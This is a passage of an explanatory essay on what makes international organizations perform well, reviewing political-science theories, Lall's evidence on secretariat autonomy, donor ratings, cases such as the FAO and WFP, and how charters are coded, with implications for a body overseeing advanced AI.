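# When international organizations perform: evidence from political science, and what it implies for a body overseeing advanced AI

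## What international organizations are, how performance is measured, and what theory predicts

An international organization (IO) is a standing body that states set up by agreement. It has members, a governing body where they make decisions, and usually a secretariat, the permanent staff under an executive head. IOs range from the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Atomic Energy Agency to the small Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization. The first formal IO, the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, dates from 1815. Thompson and Snidal, in *International organization*, report that telegraph and postal unions followed in the later nineteenth century, and that the number of IOs reached about 80 by the end of the interwar period, over 200 by the 1970s and over 300 by the early 1990s, then levelled off. Most of today's IOs are offshoots of other IOs and have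 no founding treaty.

Some international organizations (IOs) do much of what their founders asked of them, while others with similar members and tasks achieve little, and a few exist mainly on paper. Political scientists long focused more on why states create IOs and whether IOs matter at all than on whether they work. That question now has practical importance because governments and researchers have proposed international bodies to oversee advanced AI. Any such body would need a mandate, a staff, a budget and a way to find out what states and companies are doing, and existing IOs are the best available evidence on how choices about these turn out.

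### Who decides what: the United Nations

The UN has six principal organs, and its members' power differs from one to another. In the General Assembly every member state has one vote. The Assembly adopts the budget and sets each member's dues, but most of its other resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind all states. Five of the fifteen (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. The Secretariat, under the Secretary-General, drafts the budget, prepares meetings and runs field operations. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can also block a candidate. The remaining organs are the Economic and Social Council, the International Court of Justice and the Trusteeship Council, which has had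 no territory to supervise since 1994. The UN also has dozens of programmes and specialized agencies, many with their own governing bodies and budgets. A single assessment of how well "the UN" performs would therefore mean very little, so performance has to be assessed for particular parts of it.

Other IOs combine the same parts differently. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank weight votes in favor of the larger economies, which provide the capital. Many smaller bodies decide by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto.

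States can give up control to an IO in two ways. They pool authority when they accept majority voting or another rule under which no single state can block a decision. They delegate authority when they hand tasks to a secretariat, a court or another body not made up of governments. An IO can have a lot of pooling and very little delegation, for example when its assembly decides by majority vote but its staff only keep records of the meetings.

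### What counts as performing well

*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) defines performance as the extent to which an international organization achieves its stated objectives, does so cost-effectively, and responds to a wide range of public and private stakeholders. An agency that meets its targets but wastes money therefore falls short, as does one that is thrifty and attentive but gets nothing done. Performance also differs from success, which depends partly on how hard the problem is, so a fair comparison has to account for that difficulty.

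Researchers can measure an international organization's performance by its outputs, outcomes or impact. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization's outputs include catch statistics, quotas and inspection reports. If fleets then land fewer cod, that change in behaviour is an outcome. The effect on the cod stock is the impact. Each measure is closer than the last to what people care about, but the organization has less control over it. Publishing statistics on time is weak evidence that the fish are better off. A collapsing stock is equally weak evidence that the staff performed badly, because the stock depends on water temperature as well as on quotas.

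A related distinction is between process, meaning how the work gets done, and results. Process includes whether staff finish their reviews on time and spend money sensibly. Good process is at best necessary for good results, because disputes among member states can cancel out the benefits of competent administration. An IO can also use orderly procedure to distract from weak results. Results are hard to judge because they must be compared with what would have happened without the IO, which nobody can observe. Researchers have judged environmental agreements both by how much they improve on having no agreement and by how far they fall short of the best attainable outcome. The same agreement can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

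Even observers who look at the same point in the chain disagree. Tamar Gutner and Alexander Thompson called this the "eye of the beholder" problem in 2010, and Lall treats it as the first obstacle to measuring performance. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without Security Council authorization, some commentators concluded that the Council was irrelevant, and others that it was working properly. Whaling and non-whaling members of the International Whaling Commission hold opposite views of its record. Bankers may be content with the IMF's financial results while campaigners protest its inattention to poverty.

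Some of this disagreement is difference of opinion, but some comes from goals that appear in no charter. A government may not mind that an IO misses its official aims if the IO serves the government's real purpose, and important members sometimes want a weak organization. Most large IOs also evaluate themselves. Their evaluators know that the organization competes for funds, and they tend to measure whatever is easy to measure.

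Lall combines the views of several groups with less subjective evidence, such as quantitative data, reasoning that agreement among them makes the measure more trustworthy. This works less well when the groups share an interest. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), more simply judge each IO by its publicly proclaimed mission, while accepting that failure by that standard may suit some members.

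### Four features to follow

**Breadth of mandate.** A mandate is the set of tasks and subjects that states have assigned to an IO. It is broad when it covers many of them or is loosely worded. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal use the word "scope" for the number of issues covered. Their examples range from the Antarctic Treaty System, which covers scientific, economic and political issues, to a 1965 agreement between the United States and Canada on trade in cars. They concede that issues are hard to count, since trade could be one issue, or several if farm goods and manufactures count separately. The World Bank's goal of a world free of poverty is a single goal, but it is worded so loosely that it gives an evaluator almost nothing to measure against.

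**Autonomy of the secretariat.** Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), define autonomy as the range of independent action an organization has left after states set up their controls. They distinguish it from discretion, which states grant deliberately when they set a goal and leave the method open. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

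The inspectors' case also shows the need to distinguish formal autonomy, which the written rules confer, from actual autonomy, which staff have in practice. Lall measures both by whether officials set the agenda (by proposing policies, drafting the budget and preparing the governing body's work programme), whether a single state can veto decisions, and whether the IO has money from sources other than states. Because the last two tests concern voting and money, his findings about "autonomy" are partly about pooling and budgets. This matters when comparing them with studies that count only the powers of the staff.

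**Independence of the budget.** IOs have four main sources of money. Members pay compulsory dues under an agreed formula. Donors make voluntary core contributions, choosing the amount but not the use, and earmarked contributions, which are tied to a theme, country or project of their choice. Some IOs also earn their own income. For example, the World Intellectual Property Organization draws most of its revenue from fees on international patent and trademark filings. Dues and voluntary core contributions together make up core funding, which an IO may spend on its mandate as it sees fit. Even compulsory dues can be unreliable, because a large member can pay late, as the United States has done at the UN.

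**Powers of verification.** Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. In the weakest form, an IO collects figures that members report about themselves. A stronger form compares reports from different parties. The International Coffee Organization, for instance, gathered importing countries' records of what exporting countries had shipped, which made it harder for an exporter to hide sales. In the strongest form, an IO sends inspectors. Enforcement, which means penalizing violators, is a separate power that IOs seldom hold. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can find that a member broke the rules and authorize retaliation, but the injured member has to carry it out.

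### What the rival theories predict

Functionalism is a theory of why states create IOs. In the version that Dunoff's *The Law and Politics of International Organizations* associates with Robert Keohane's 1984 book *After Hegemony*, they do so to address problems they cannot solve as well alone or through looser arrangements. An IO makes bargaining easier, supplies information, allows trades across issues and gives each state more reason to consider its future dealings with the others. *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal 1998) identifies centralization and independence as the properties that make formal organizations useful for this. By this reasoning, a secretariat with some independence and some ability to monitor should outperform a forum that only hosts talks.

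Functionalism has trouble explaining why institutions fail. Lall points out that its adherents assume, usually without saying so, that institutions deliver the benefits their creators wanted. If that were generally true, performance would vary little.

Rational design theory, the work of Koremenos and colleagues, carries the functionalist idea into detail: states choose the features of an institution to fit the problem they face. It builds on a result in game theory, the Folk theorem, according to which parties who meet again and again can sustain cooperation with no enforcer above them, provided they care enough about the future. A textbook calculation shows where verification comes in. Suppose a state gains c in each period of mutual cooperation, t in a period when it cheats while others comply, and p in every period after cooperation has collapsed, with t larger than c and c larger than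 p. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the state puts on the next period relative to this one. If others detect cheating with probability q, and respond by ending cooperation for good, then keeping the agreement pays when

δ ≥ (t − c) / [(t − c) + q(c − p)]

With t = 5, c = 3, p = 1 and certain detection, δ must be at least 0.5 for governments to comply. If only one violation in four is detected, the threshold rises to 0.8, and many governments that would have complied no longer will. A bigger temptation also raises the threshold, to 0.75 if t is 9 and detection is certain. Koremenos and colleagues use this minimum value of δ to measure how severe an enforcement problem is.

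This reasoning leads to conjectures about each design feature. States will centralize tasks such as monitoring when they cannot easily see what others do, when there are many of them, and when they are tempted to cheat. They will widen an institution's scope when members want different things, because a wider agenda allows trades. For example, rich states that care about the environment can offer technology to poorer states that care about growth. But each added issue lengthens the bargaining and gives some member another chance to hold out for more, and failure on one issue can prevent agreement on the others. As membership grows, majority voting should replace individual vetoes, and where members contribute unequally, those who contribute more should have more control.

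These claims are about which designs states choose. Unless states choose well, the claims imply little about which designs work, and Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that many attempts at design fail. States' choices can also make comparisons between IOs misleading. If states give strong inspection powers mainly to IOs whose members are most tempted to cheat, cheating may be more common in those IOs than in IOs with weak powers. A simple comparison would then make inspection look useless even if it reduces cheating.

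Principal-agent theory holds that an IO may not do what the states that created it want. States are the principals, who grant authority conditionally and can take it back, and the IO is their agent. Hawkins and colleagues write that an agent can fail its principals by shirking, which means putting in less effort than it could, or by letting policy slip toward its own preferences. States respond by screening, monitoring and sanctioning their agents, all of which take resources. In this theory, autonomy can help or harm the states that allow it. Hawkins and colleagues also find that controlling an IO is not inherently harder than controlling a domestic government agency. Public choice work by Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher, a more pessimistic branch of the same family of theories, assumes that officials want larger budgets and more influence, and predicts that performance falls as control loosens.

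The theory's predictions depend largely on what officials want, which the theory does not specify. Barnett and Finnemore mention that many officials of NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations, which is hard to explain if officials want to extend their authority.

Barnett and Finnemore's own explanation for poor performance is bureaucracy itself. An IO's authority comes from its impersonal rules and its expertise, and they argue that these same qualities can lead it to act against its mission. Staff can come to treat a procedure as the goal. Officials of the UN and other IOs came to see elections as a mark of success and held some even where the evidence suggested it was too early. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent. Staff can also apply the same policy everywhere.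 In the Asian financial crisis, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates to governments that had not overspent, much as it had in Latin America, and later admitted that this made matters worse. Exceptions to safety rules can also become routine, a pattern Barnett and Finnemore take from a study of the *Challenger* shuttle disaster. Vague missions, weak outside feedback and strong professional cultures make such failures more likely. *Rules for the World* (2004), their later book, again portrays IOs as rule-making bureaucracies that can become obsessed with their own rules.

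Lall reads this work as implying that autonomous IOs perform worse than tightly controlled ones, but the 1999 article is more cautious. It calls the link between bureaucracy and failure probabilistic and allows that an organization's culture can produce good conduct as well as bad. Its cases are all failures, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

In his 2011 work on informal governance, Randall Stone instead blames states for poor performance. As Lall summarizes the argument, states are often willing to interfere with an IO when their core foreign policy interests are at stake, even at the expense of its performance, and no court or police force enforces the written rules against them. Lall's own theory, that such interference does more damage than wayward staff, builds on this argument. If Stone is right, formal autonomy is a poor guide to actual autonomy, and an IO will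 be least dependable on the matters its powerful members care about most.

Realists go further and doubt that design has much effect of its own. They argue that IOs reflect the distribution of power. Dunoff quotes the leading realist Kenneth Waltz: "whether institutions have strong or weak effects depends on what states intend." On this view, an IO performs well because powerful states want it to, and its rules result from that wish. Critics usually reply that states would not fight so hard over rules that made no difference. Koremenos and colleagues add that Germany and Japan still play modest roles at the UN because they could not undo the 1944–45 decision to deny them permanent seats on the Security Council. That example is good evidence that rules can outlast the balance of power behind them, but it does not show whether better rules produce better performance.

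The table shows what each theory implies for performance. Few of the theorists wrote directly about budgets or inspection, so some entries apply their reasoning to cases they did not discuss.

| Theory | Broad mandate | Autonomous secretariat | Independent budget | Verification powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Helps if the problem is broad | Helps | Helps, by supporting independence | Help where cheating is hard to see |
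| Rational design | Helps when it allows trades among unlike members, until bargaining costs outweigh them | Depends on the problem; states keep it limited | Financing is one of the ways states keep control | Help most with many members, hidden behaviour or strong temptation |
| Principal-agent theory | Loose goals leave more room for slack | Helps if staff share the states' aims, harms if not | Weakens a sanction that states hold over staff | Help if states can trust the inspectors |
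| Bureaucratic pathology | Vague missions harm | Raises the risk of failure, especially with weak feedback | May remove a source of feedback | Can decay into routine |
| Informal control by powerful states | No clear prediction | Only actual autonomy helps | Helps, by removing a lever | Fail when a powerful state's core interests are at stake |
| Realism | No effect of its own | No effect of its own | No effect of its own | Work only where powerful states want them to |

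The theories disagree most in the autonomy column, where they variously predict a gain, a loss and no effect. They disagree less about mandates, although rational design gives a reason to expect some benefit from a broad mandate, and the pathology argument does not.

### Reading the statistical evidence

Many tests of these predictions use regression, which finds the equation that best predicts one quantity from several others. A simple version might be performance rating = a + b × autonomy + further terms for staff size, age and so on, where b is the regression coefficient for autonomy. If autonomy runs from 0 to 10 and b is 0.3, an IO one point higher on autonomy is rated, on average, 0.3 points higher than an IO that matches it on the other traits in the equation. The two may still differ in traits the equation omits. Each coefficient has a margin of error, which is wide in a sample of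 fifty or sixty IOs, so a study that finds "no significant effect" may have had too few cases to detect one.

A coefficient describes a pattern but doesn't by itself establish the cause. If IOs with plenty of core funding get better ratings, the freedom to decide how to spend it may have improved their work. Equally, the causation may be reversed, with donors trusting IOs that were already doing well. A third factor may also drive both, such as a technical subject that attracts able staff and keeps politicians away.

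Selection is a particular problem when judging treaties, because states tend to join agreements they already mean to keep. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states unwilling to accept the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty have generally stayed out instead of signing and cheating. A high compliance rate among signatories therefore partly reflects who signed. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the related point in 1996 that good compliance may only mean a treaty requires little.

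One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes the feature under study for reasons unrelated to performance. Suppose an IO collects dues, its core funding, in Swiss francs and earmarked gifts in dollars. When the franc rises against the dollar, core funding becomes a larger share of the budget for reasons unrelated to the quality of the IO's work. If a typical rise adds 10 percentage points to the core share and is followed by a 0.2-point gain in the IO's rating, the implied effect is 0.02 rating points for each percentage point of core share.

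The calculation is valid only if the instrument affects performance through that one channel. This assumption is doubtful here, because a stronger franc also raises the dollar value of the whole budget, and the extra money could explain the better rating. With a single instrument, researchers cannot use the data to test the assumption, so readers have to judge whether it is plausible.

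## Comparisons of whole organizations by performance rating

Scholars used to test claims about the autonomy of IOs on one organization at a time. Lall built the first data set of performance scores for many IOs and used it to compare those that states control closely with those they mostly leave alone. The IOs left alone performed much better. Written guarantees of independence made little difference. Both findings depend heavily on who did the scoring and which organizations they scored.

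### How founders become the problem

Lall's argument draws on what economists call time inconsistency. A government may sincerely want low inflation and still be tempted to let prices rise before an election. The standard remedy is to hand interest rates to an independent central bank. Lall sees the founders of IOs in much the same position. At the start, each state expects to gain from the shared goal and cannot tell which later decisions will hurt it. Years later, when a decision threatens its exporters or helps a rival, it presses the IO to change course. When enough members do this, the IO ends up serving their separate national interests and does its original job badly.

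He assumes only that staff members' ambitions seldom clash with the mission, not that staff are selfless. Officials who want a larger budget have a better chance of getting one if donors think the organization works, and people who care about hunger are more likely than others to apply to a food agency.

In Lall's account, the central-bank remedy fails for IOs because no court enforces the rules. Founders also misjudge how much control they will want later. Amending a charter usually takes a supermajority, so a government that regrets the bargain finds it easier to ignore the rules than to change them. Ignoring them does some harm to its reputation, which is why Lall expects written rules to have a weak effect instead of none. He predicts that actual autonomy is strongly linked to performance, and that formal autonomy is weakly linked to both.

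### Who graded the organizations

Around 2010, several donor governments began to grade the IOs they fund, mainly to find out which gave value for money. Lall collected grades that Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark published between 2008 and 2013. They cover 53 organizations, including five public–private partnerships and two non-governmental bodies that states helped create. Britain and Australia each graded 41 organizations, while Denmark graded only 17.

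The British and Australian reviewers scored IOs on six criteria: delivery of results, contribution to international goals, attention to cost, financial management, transparency and accountability, and strategic management. They consulted governments, charities, businesses and IO staff, and checked the answers against quantitative sources such as an index of aid transparency. Lall combined the scores from each government that used several criteria into a single index with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that keeps as much of their variation as possible. He also averaged the five governments' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

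Donor governments' grades agree fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This is some evidence against the worry that each government praises the IOs that serve it. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, the book that followed the article, adds that a government that wanted to reward obedience would give high marks to the IOs it controls, which would hide the pattern he found.

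This second point is persuasive, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers did not work independently. All five drew on surveys by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of donor countries that assesses IOs jointly, and the Danish and Dutch reviewers also used the British review. Reviewers who rely on the same evidence tend to reach the same verdicts, even if the evidence is poor. Aid agencies in rich countries may also have similar ideas about what a well-run organization looks like.

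Researchers on earmarked funding also use MOPAN's grades. When Lall wrote his book, the network had 18 members and a small secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris. It surveys governments, civil society, academics and firms in developing countries, which gives it an advantage over a ministry's desk review. It also reads the IO's documents and interviews its staff. But in the book's data, its scores correlate at 0.69 with the British ones and at 0.02 with the Swedish ones, which overlap with it only in 2010 and 2011. MOPAN also switched from a six-point scale to a four-point scale in 2015, and Lall discarded its 2010 survey scores because a different method had made them systematically lower. A change in an IO's MOPAN score over time may therefore reflect a change in method.

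### Autonomy on paper and in practice

To measure actual autonomy, Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 organizations between September 2013 and January 2015. An IO gets one point if its staff propose new policies, one if they draft the annual budget and one if they prepare the governing body's agenda. It gets another point if the governing body usually decides by majority vote, half a point if it needs a supermajority and nothing if it needs unanimity. The last two indicators, taken from financial statements, are the share of contributions from non-state donors and the share of income that the IO earns itself. The total ranges from 0 to 6. He then measured formal autonomy by scoring the same six items from charters and rules of procedure.

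The survey provides limited evidence because each IO's head gave yes-or-no answers to questions that needed longer ones, and did so after the governments had issued their grades. If good grades had by then led members to stop interfering with the staff, autonomy would be a result of performance rather than its cause.

The scores for formal and actual autonomy are only loosely related. They correlate at 0.35, which means formal autonomy accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in actual autonomy. In almost four-fifths of the organizations, the two scores differ even after rounding to whole points. Lall calls the correlation statistically insignificant, which is puzzling because 0.35 among 53 cases is clearly significant by the usual test.

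In regressions of the average rating, actual autonomy has a statistically significant coefficient of 0.111, while formal autonomy has a coefficient of 0.018 that is not significant. Both regressions control for the number of staff, the organization's age and whether it has field offices. Suppose two IOs are alike in those respects, but staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda in one, while committees of government delegates do so in the other. The staff-run IO has three more points of actual autonomy, so its expected rating is about 0.33 higher (3 × 0.111) on the scale from 0 to 1. Given the margin of error, the gap could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.52.

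Three extra points of *formal* autonomy are associated with a gain of about 0.05, with a margin of error running from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.18. The data are therefore compatible with formal rules having no effect or helping modestly.

The result for actual autonomy is fairly robust. It appears for 16 of the 18 individual criteria in the British, Australian, Dutch and Swedish reviews. It also holds when Lall leaves out the partnerships and non-governmental bodies, drops the most influential cases, or adds controls for subject area and for how unequal the members are in power. It disappears only in the small Danish sample.

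Even so, actual autonomy and the control variables together explain only 22 percent of the variation in the average rating. Steinebach (2024), in a review of *Making International Institutions Work*, observes that IOs with similar autonomy can perform very differently, and thinks the staff are the missing part of the explanation. Some secretariats build support for their policies, while others seem to accept whatever happens to them. Lall's survey measures what staff are able to do, but not how well or eagerly they do it.

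### What protects a secretariat

Lall finds that autonomy is associated with technical work and with working alliances with charities, companies, other IOs and similar partners. These alliances help only if the partners do real work with the IO, share its goals and have their own resources. Such partners can lobby governments at home, publicize the damage that interference would do and supply money that states withhold.

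Technical work protects staff in a different way, because when a policy takes years of training to design, government delegates struggle to write a rival proposal or even to see whether the staff's version will hurt their country. Expertise can also bring in money, because an IO can sell publications and advice. Public choice theorists regard the information gap between staff and delegates as a danger, since staff can use it to avoid scrutiny.

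In the regressions, each extra point on a four-point index of alliances is associated with about 0.24 more points of actual autonomy, and an IO whose staff conduct their own policy research scores 0.69 points higher than one whose staff do not. Whether staff conduct research is a doubtful measure of how technical an IO's work is. Staff may do independent research because states already leave them alone, which would make the research a result of autonomy.

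Lall also uses technical complexity as an instrument for autonomy, to check whether good ratings lead to autonomy rather than the reverse. The result holds, and complexity predicts autonomy strongly enough to pass the standard test. But complexity may also go with better performance for reasons unrelated to autonomy. One of his two measures of complexity is the share of senior managers with a graduate qualification in the IO's field, and well-qualified managers presumably do better work regardless of who sets the agenda. Lall asks readers to treat these estimates with caution.

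### Two food agencies in Rome

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) look like a good comparison. Both are based in Rome, include nearly every state as a member, have a mandate to reduce hunger and, when Lall wrote, had about 4,000 full-time staff. Both also have founding rules that give their staff considerable power. Yet on the combined British and Australian ratings of 50 organizations, the WFP had the eighth-highest score and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

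States created the FAO in 1945 to end hunger, raise nutrition and improve rural living standards. Under its constitution, the director-general proposes policies, drafts the budget and sets the agenda, and the members decide most questions by majority. One senior official told Lall that "the rules say one thing, but member states do something else." In practice, committees of government delegates write the main policies and fill the agenda, and the members decide almost everything by consensus.

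Members began to use that control almost at once. In 1946 Western food producers, above all the United States, blocked a staff plan for a World Food Board because they feared that a global food reserve would lower farm prices. In 1954 they got the FAO's council to endorse guidelines that barred food aid from displacing a recipient's commercial imports. Critics thought this defeated the purpose of the aid. Decolonization then brought in many new members who wanted more aid and field programmes. From 1980 the richer states responded by cutting, delaying or withholding contributions, and occasionally by threatening to leave. The FAO fell back on work that threatened no member's interests, such as statistics, advice and voluntary codes.

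The UN and the FAO set up the WFP in 1962 to deliver food aid. Its staff write the plans, the budget and nearly every proposal, and the executive board of 36 states usually approves them in a meeting of an hour or two. During the Cold War the staff pushed through projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam against informal opposition from the United States, historically the largest donor. Statistical studies that Lall cites find that WFP aid closely follows need and hardly reflects donors' political interests, unlike the food aid governments give directly. The agency also came to buy more than three-quarters of its food locally or regionally, although some donors preferred to ship their own surpluses.

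The Cold War projects fit the theory less well than he suggests. In most of those cases, the United States allowed the decision because it expected to lose a vote, and the WFP's written rules provide for a majority vote when consensus fails. So a formal rule protected the staff in those cases, though members seldom had to invoke it.

Lall traces the difference between the agencies to the two protections he found in the regressions. Moving food across the world within days takes logistical expertise, and more than half of the WFP's senior managers had a graduate degree in engineering or business administration in 2011. At the FAO, only the director-general had a graduate degree in agricultural science or public health. The WFP also relies on partners to hand out the food, and it worked with 170 charities in 1988 and 1,120 in 1998. According to a WFP official, pressure from groups such as CARE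 and Save the Children helped persuade the United States to stop opposing local purchasing.

| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the budget and main policies in practice | Committees of member states | Staff |
| How members usually decide | Consensus | Consensus, with votes on sensitive matters |
| Contributions from non-state donors, 2004–13 | 12% | 15% |
| Income the agency earns itself, 2004–13 | 3% | 5% |
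| Partnerships in name only | 58% | None |
| Working partners active in the same field | 57% | 84% |
| Partners' spending relative to the agency's own | 7 times | 82 times |
| Administrative costs as a share of spending | About 20% | 7% |

The funding rows are nearly equal and together add only about 0.05 points to the WFP's lead on the six-point index. The comparison therefore supports giving staff control of the agenda but provides almost no evidence about an independent budget.

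The difference in results is also hard to interpret because the agencies do such different work. An agency that buys and ships millions of tons of food has low overheads relative to its spending, while one that produces data and advice spends most of its money on staff. Lall judges the WFP by an output, the number of people it feeds, which rose from 15 million in 1980 to an average of 97 million a year in the decade before he wrote. He judges the FAO by an impact, the number of undernourished people in the world, which barely changed over forty years. Neither agency could have controlled that number, and because world population grew by about 80 percent in that time, the undernourished share fell by nearly half. The history of blocked plans and withheld money is better evidence of harm from interference than the comparison of results.

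### More years of ratings

The 2023 book covers 54 institutions. Lall adds MOPAN's grades to those of the five governments and extends the period to 2018, giving 293 observations, each of one institution in one year. He measures autonomy in the year before each rating, which removes the most serious part of the timing problem. He also gives no credit for majority voting where members have unequal votes. A typical difference in actual autonomy (one standard deviation) is now associated with a move from the middle of the ratings to the 74th percentile. The same difference in formal autonomy is associated with a move only to the 52nd.

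The correlation between the two kinds of autonomy falls from 0.35 to –0.05. Judging by the averages, this may be because practice often differs from the written rules. In almost half the institutions, the governing body may decide by some form of majority vote but in fact works by consensus, which gives states more control than the rules provide. Staff, however, have more control over agendas than the rules provide. They prepare them in 90 percent of cases, though written rules require this in only 55 percent. Lall gives a charter that never mentions a power the same score as one that denies it to the staff. This makes his measure of formal autonomy noisy, which tends to weaken its apparent link with everything else, so design may matter somewhat more than his figures imply.

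The book also replaces technical complexity with a simpler idea, whether states can easily monitor the work. Designing policy interventions, running field operations and allocating money are hard to monitor, and IOs that do these things have more autonomy in practice. IOs that help states negotiate agreements have less, presumably because the states' delegates are present.

Lall estimates the effect of autonomy on performance and the reverse effect together in order to separate them. The link from autonomy to performance is then larger, and is significant for every evaluator except MOPAN. But the method assumes that alliances and tasks have no direct effect on performance. In the article, he rejected alliances as an instrument because partners might improve an IO's work directly. That objection still holds, so the larger estimate is no more trustworthy than the simple one. Even with the extra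 years of data, the evidence still comes largely from comparing different institutions rather than from watching the same ones gain or lose autonomy.

The book also tests whether performance is related to mandate breadth, measured as the number of subject areas in which an institution is substantially involved. The estimates differ in sign across evaluators, and none is significant. On the average rating, each extra subject area is associated with a loss of about 0.11 index points, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.43 to a gain of 0.22. A typical difference in actual autonomy corresponds to 0.73 points, so a few extra subjects could matter a great deal or not at all. The evidence that IOs do well when their members have similar foreign policies is slightly stronger.

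### Four health organizations

The book's second set of cases compares the World Health Organization (WHO), the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. By mean donor score, Gavi ranks third of the 54 institutions, the Global Fund tenth, UNAIDS 25th and WHO 43rd. Lall credits Gavi with enabling the immunization of more than 820 million children since 2000, and faults WHO for failing to build the programmes and monitoring systems needed to fight the deadliest infectious diseases. According to Steinebach's summary of the chapter, the differences in performance match differences in the organizations' actual autonomy, not their formal autonomy.

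The ratings also follow the kind of task. Gavi and the Global Fund raise money and spend it on vaccines or on three named diseases, and donors can count what the money buys. WHO is responsible for the whole of health, including standards, outbreak alerts and advice to governments that may not want it. A narrow mandate and a measurable product could explain much of the gap even if autonomy had no effect. Gavi and the Global Fund also reserve board seats for non-state partners. If partners protect a secretariat, the founders of these two organizations wrote that protection into the design, which is in tension with the claim that design cannot secure autonomy.

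### Does autonomy cost accountability?

Lall argues that IOs do not have to give up accountability to gain autonomy from governments. He points to what he calls second-wave accountability: independent evaluation offices, rules that give the public access to documents, and complaint procedures for people harmed by a project. He argues that the conditions that foster autonomy, such as close ties with outside partners, also make an IO more likely to adopt these mechanisms. The mechanisms can then improve performance by exposing operational problems early.

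This is plausible, but it partly changes the question. Second-wave mechanisms mainly serve people and groups outside government. A complaints procedure for villagers near a dam does little for a finance ministry that has lost its say over an IO's budget. Governments deciding whether to fund or join a body will still care about control over it. In a review essay on the book, Mansfield asks why stakeholders so often continue to support IOs that perform poorly. He also warns that effective IOs can have unexpected harmful side effects. Donor grades would probably miss many of these, because the reviewers mostly asked whether an IO was achieving its own goals and managing itself well.

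### What the sample leaves out

More than three-quarters of the organizations in the 2017 data work on economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health. Lall shows that the later sample resembles IOs in general by subject, though it somewhat overrepresents humanitarian bodies. It is less typical by function, since institutions were included mostly because aid agencies funded them. The 54 organizations include neither the International Atomic Energy Agency nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the two best-known international inspectorates.

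Ten of the twelve best-rated institutions are banks, funds or investors, and the other two, the WFP and the International Committee of the Red Cross, deliver relief. UNESCO, the International Labour Organization, the FAO and WHO, which put more of their effort into standards, data and advice, are all in the bottom twelve. Spending money on visible goods may be easier to do well than changing how governments behave, and it is easier to document for a reviewer from an aid agency.

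This matters for the book's only evidence on verification. On average about a quarter of the institutions monitor whether states comply with policies, and these tend to have less actual autonomy and lower ratings, with correlations between monitoring and ratings of –0.21 to –0.42 depending on the evaluator. But Lall doesn't test the effect of monitoring on ratings with other traits held constant. Institutions that distribute money tend to get higher ratings from all six evaluators, and those that monitor compliance seldom distribute money. The low scores may therefore reflect what aid agencies value rather than a failure of monitoring. The World Trade Organization, whose work is mostly rules and disputes, ranks 14th. A body overseeing advanced AI would probably spend most of its time on standards and compliance, and few of the rated organizations resemble it.

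## Voting rules, delegated powers and breadth of mandate

Charters, treaties and rules of procedure go back much further than donor grades, so researchers have used them to compare voting rules, delegated powers and mandates across several decades. These documents show only formal autonomy, which Lall found to be a poor guide to how independent staff are in practice.

### Turning a charter into numbers

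Much of this work uses the Measure of International Authority, a data set that follows 76 IOs year by year from 1950. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues now offer scores up to 2019 in *International authority*. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (Hooghe and Marks 2017) describes the procedure. Coders answer 34 questions about each IO, such as who drafts the budget and whether policy decisions bind the members. They rely on written rules, check them against secondary sources, and flag answers when the information is thin or contradictory, coders disagree, or the case falls between two categories.

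*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) combines the answers into one score for pooling and one for delegation, each between 0 and 1. It scores six kinds of decision separately: admitting members, suspending them, amending the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that do not pay, and making policy.

The pooling score is 0 if each state decides for itself, 0.33 if a body of member states decides by unanimity or consensus, 0.66 if it needs a supermajority and 1 if a simple majority is enough. Coders reduce the score if the decision does not fully bind members or if national governments have to ratify it. They score making proposals and taking the final decision separately, then average the two.

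Delegation has three parts: who makes proposals, who makes the final decision, and who settles disputes. A body of government delegates scores 0 and an independent secretariat scores 1. If both can make proposals, coders average the two scores.

The budget of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is a simple example. The IMO's council, made up of member states, drafts the budget with some help from the secretariat, and an assembly of all members adopts it. Both bodies decide by simple majority. If the budget binds every member, pooling scores 1 for both the proposal and the final decision, for an average of 1. On delegation, the proposal scores 0.5, the average of 0 for the council and 1 for the secretariat, and the final decision scores 0 because only states vote. If no court or arbitrator could hear a dispute about the budget, dispute settlement would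 also score 0, and the delegation score would be (0.5 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. Coders repeat this for the other five kinds of decision and average the results. A convention that the IMO adopted by the same majority would score 0.5 on pooling for the final decision if it bound only the states that ratified it.

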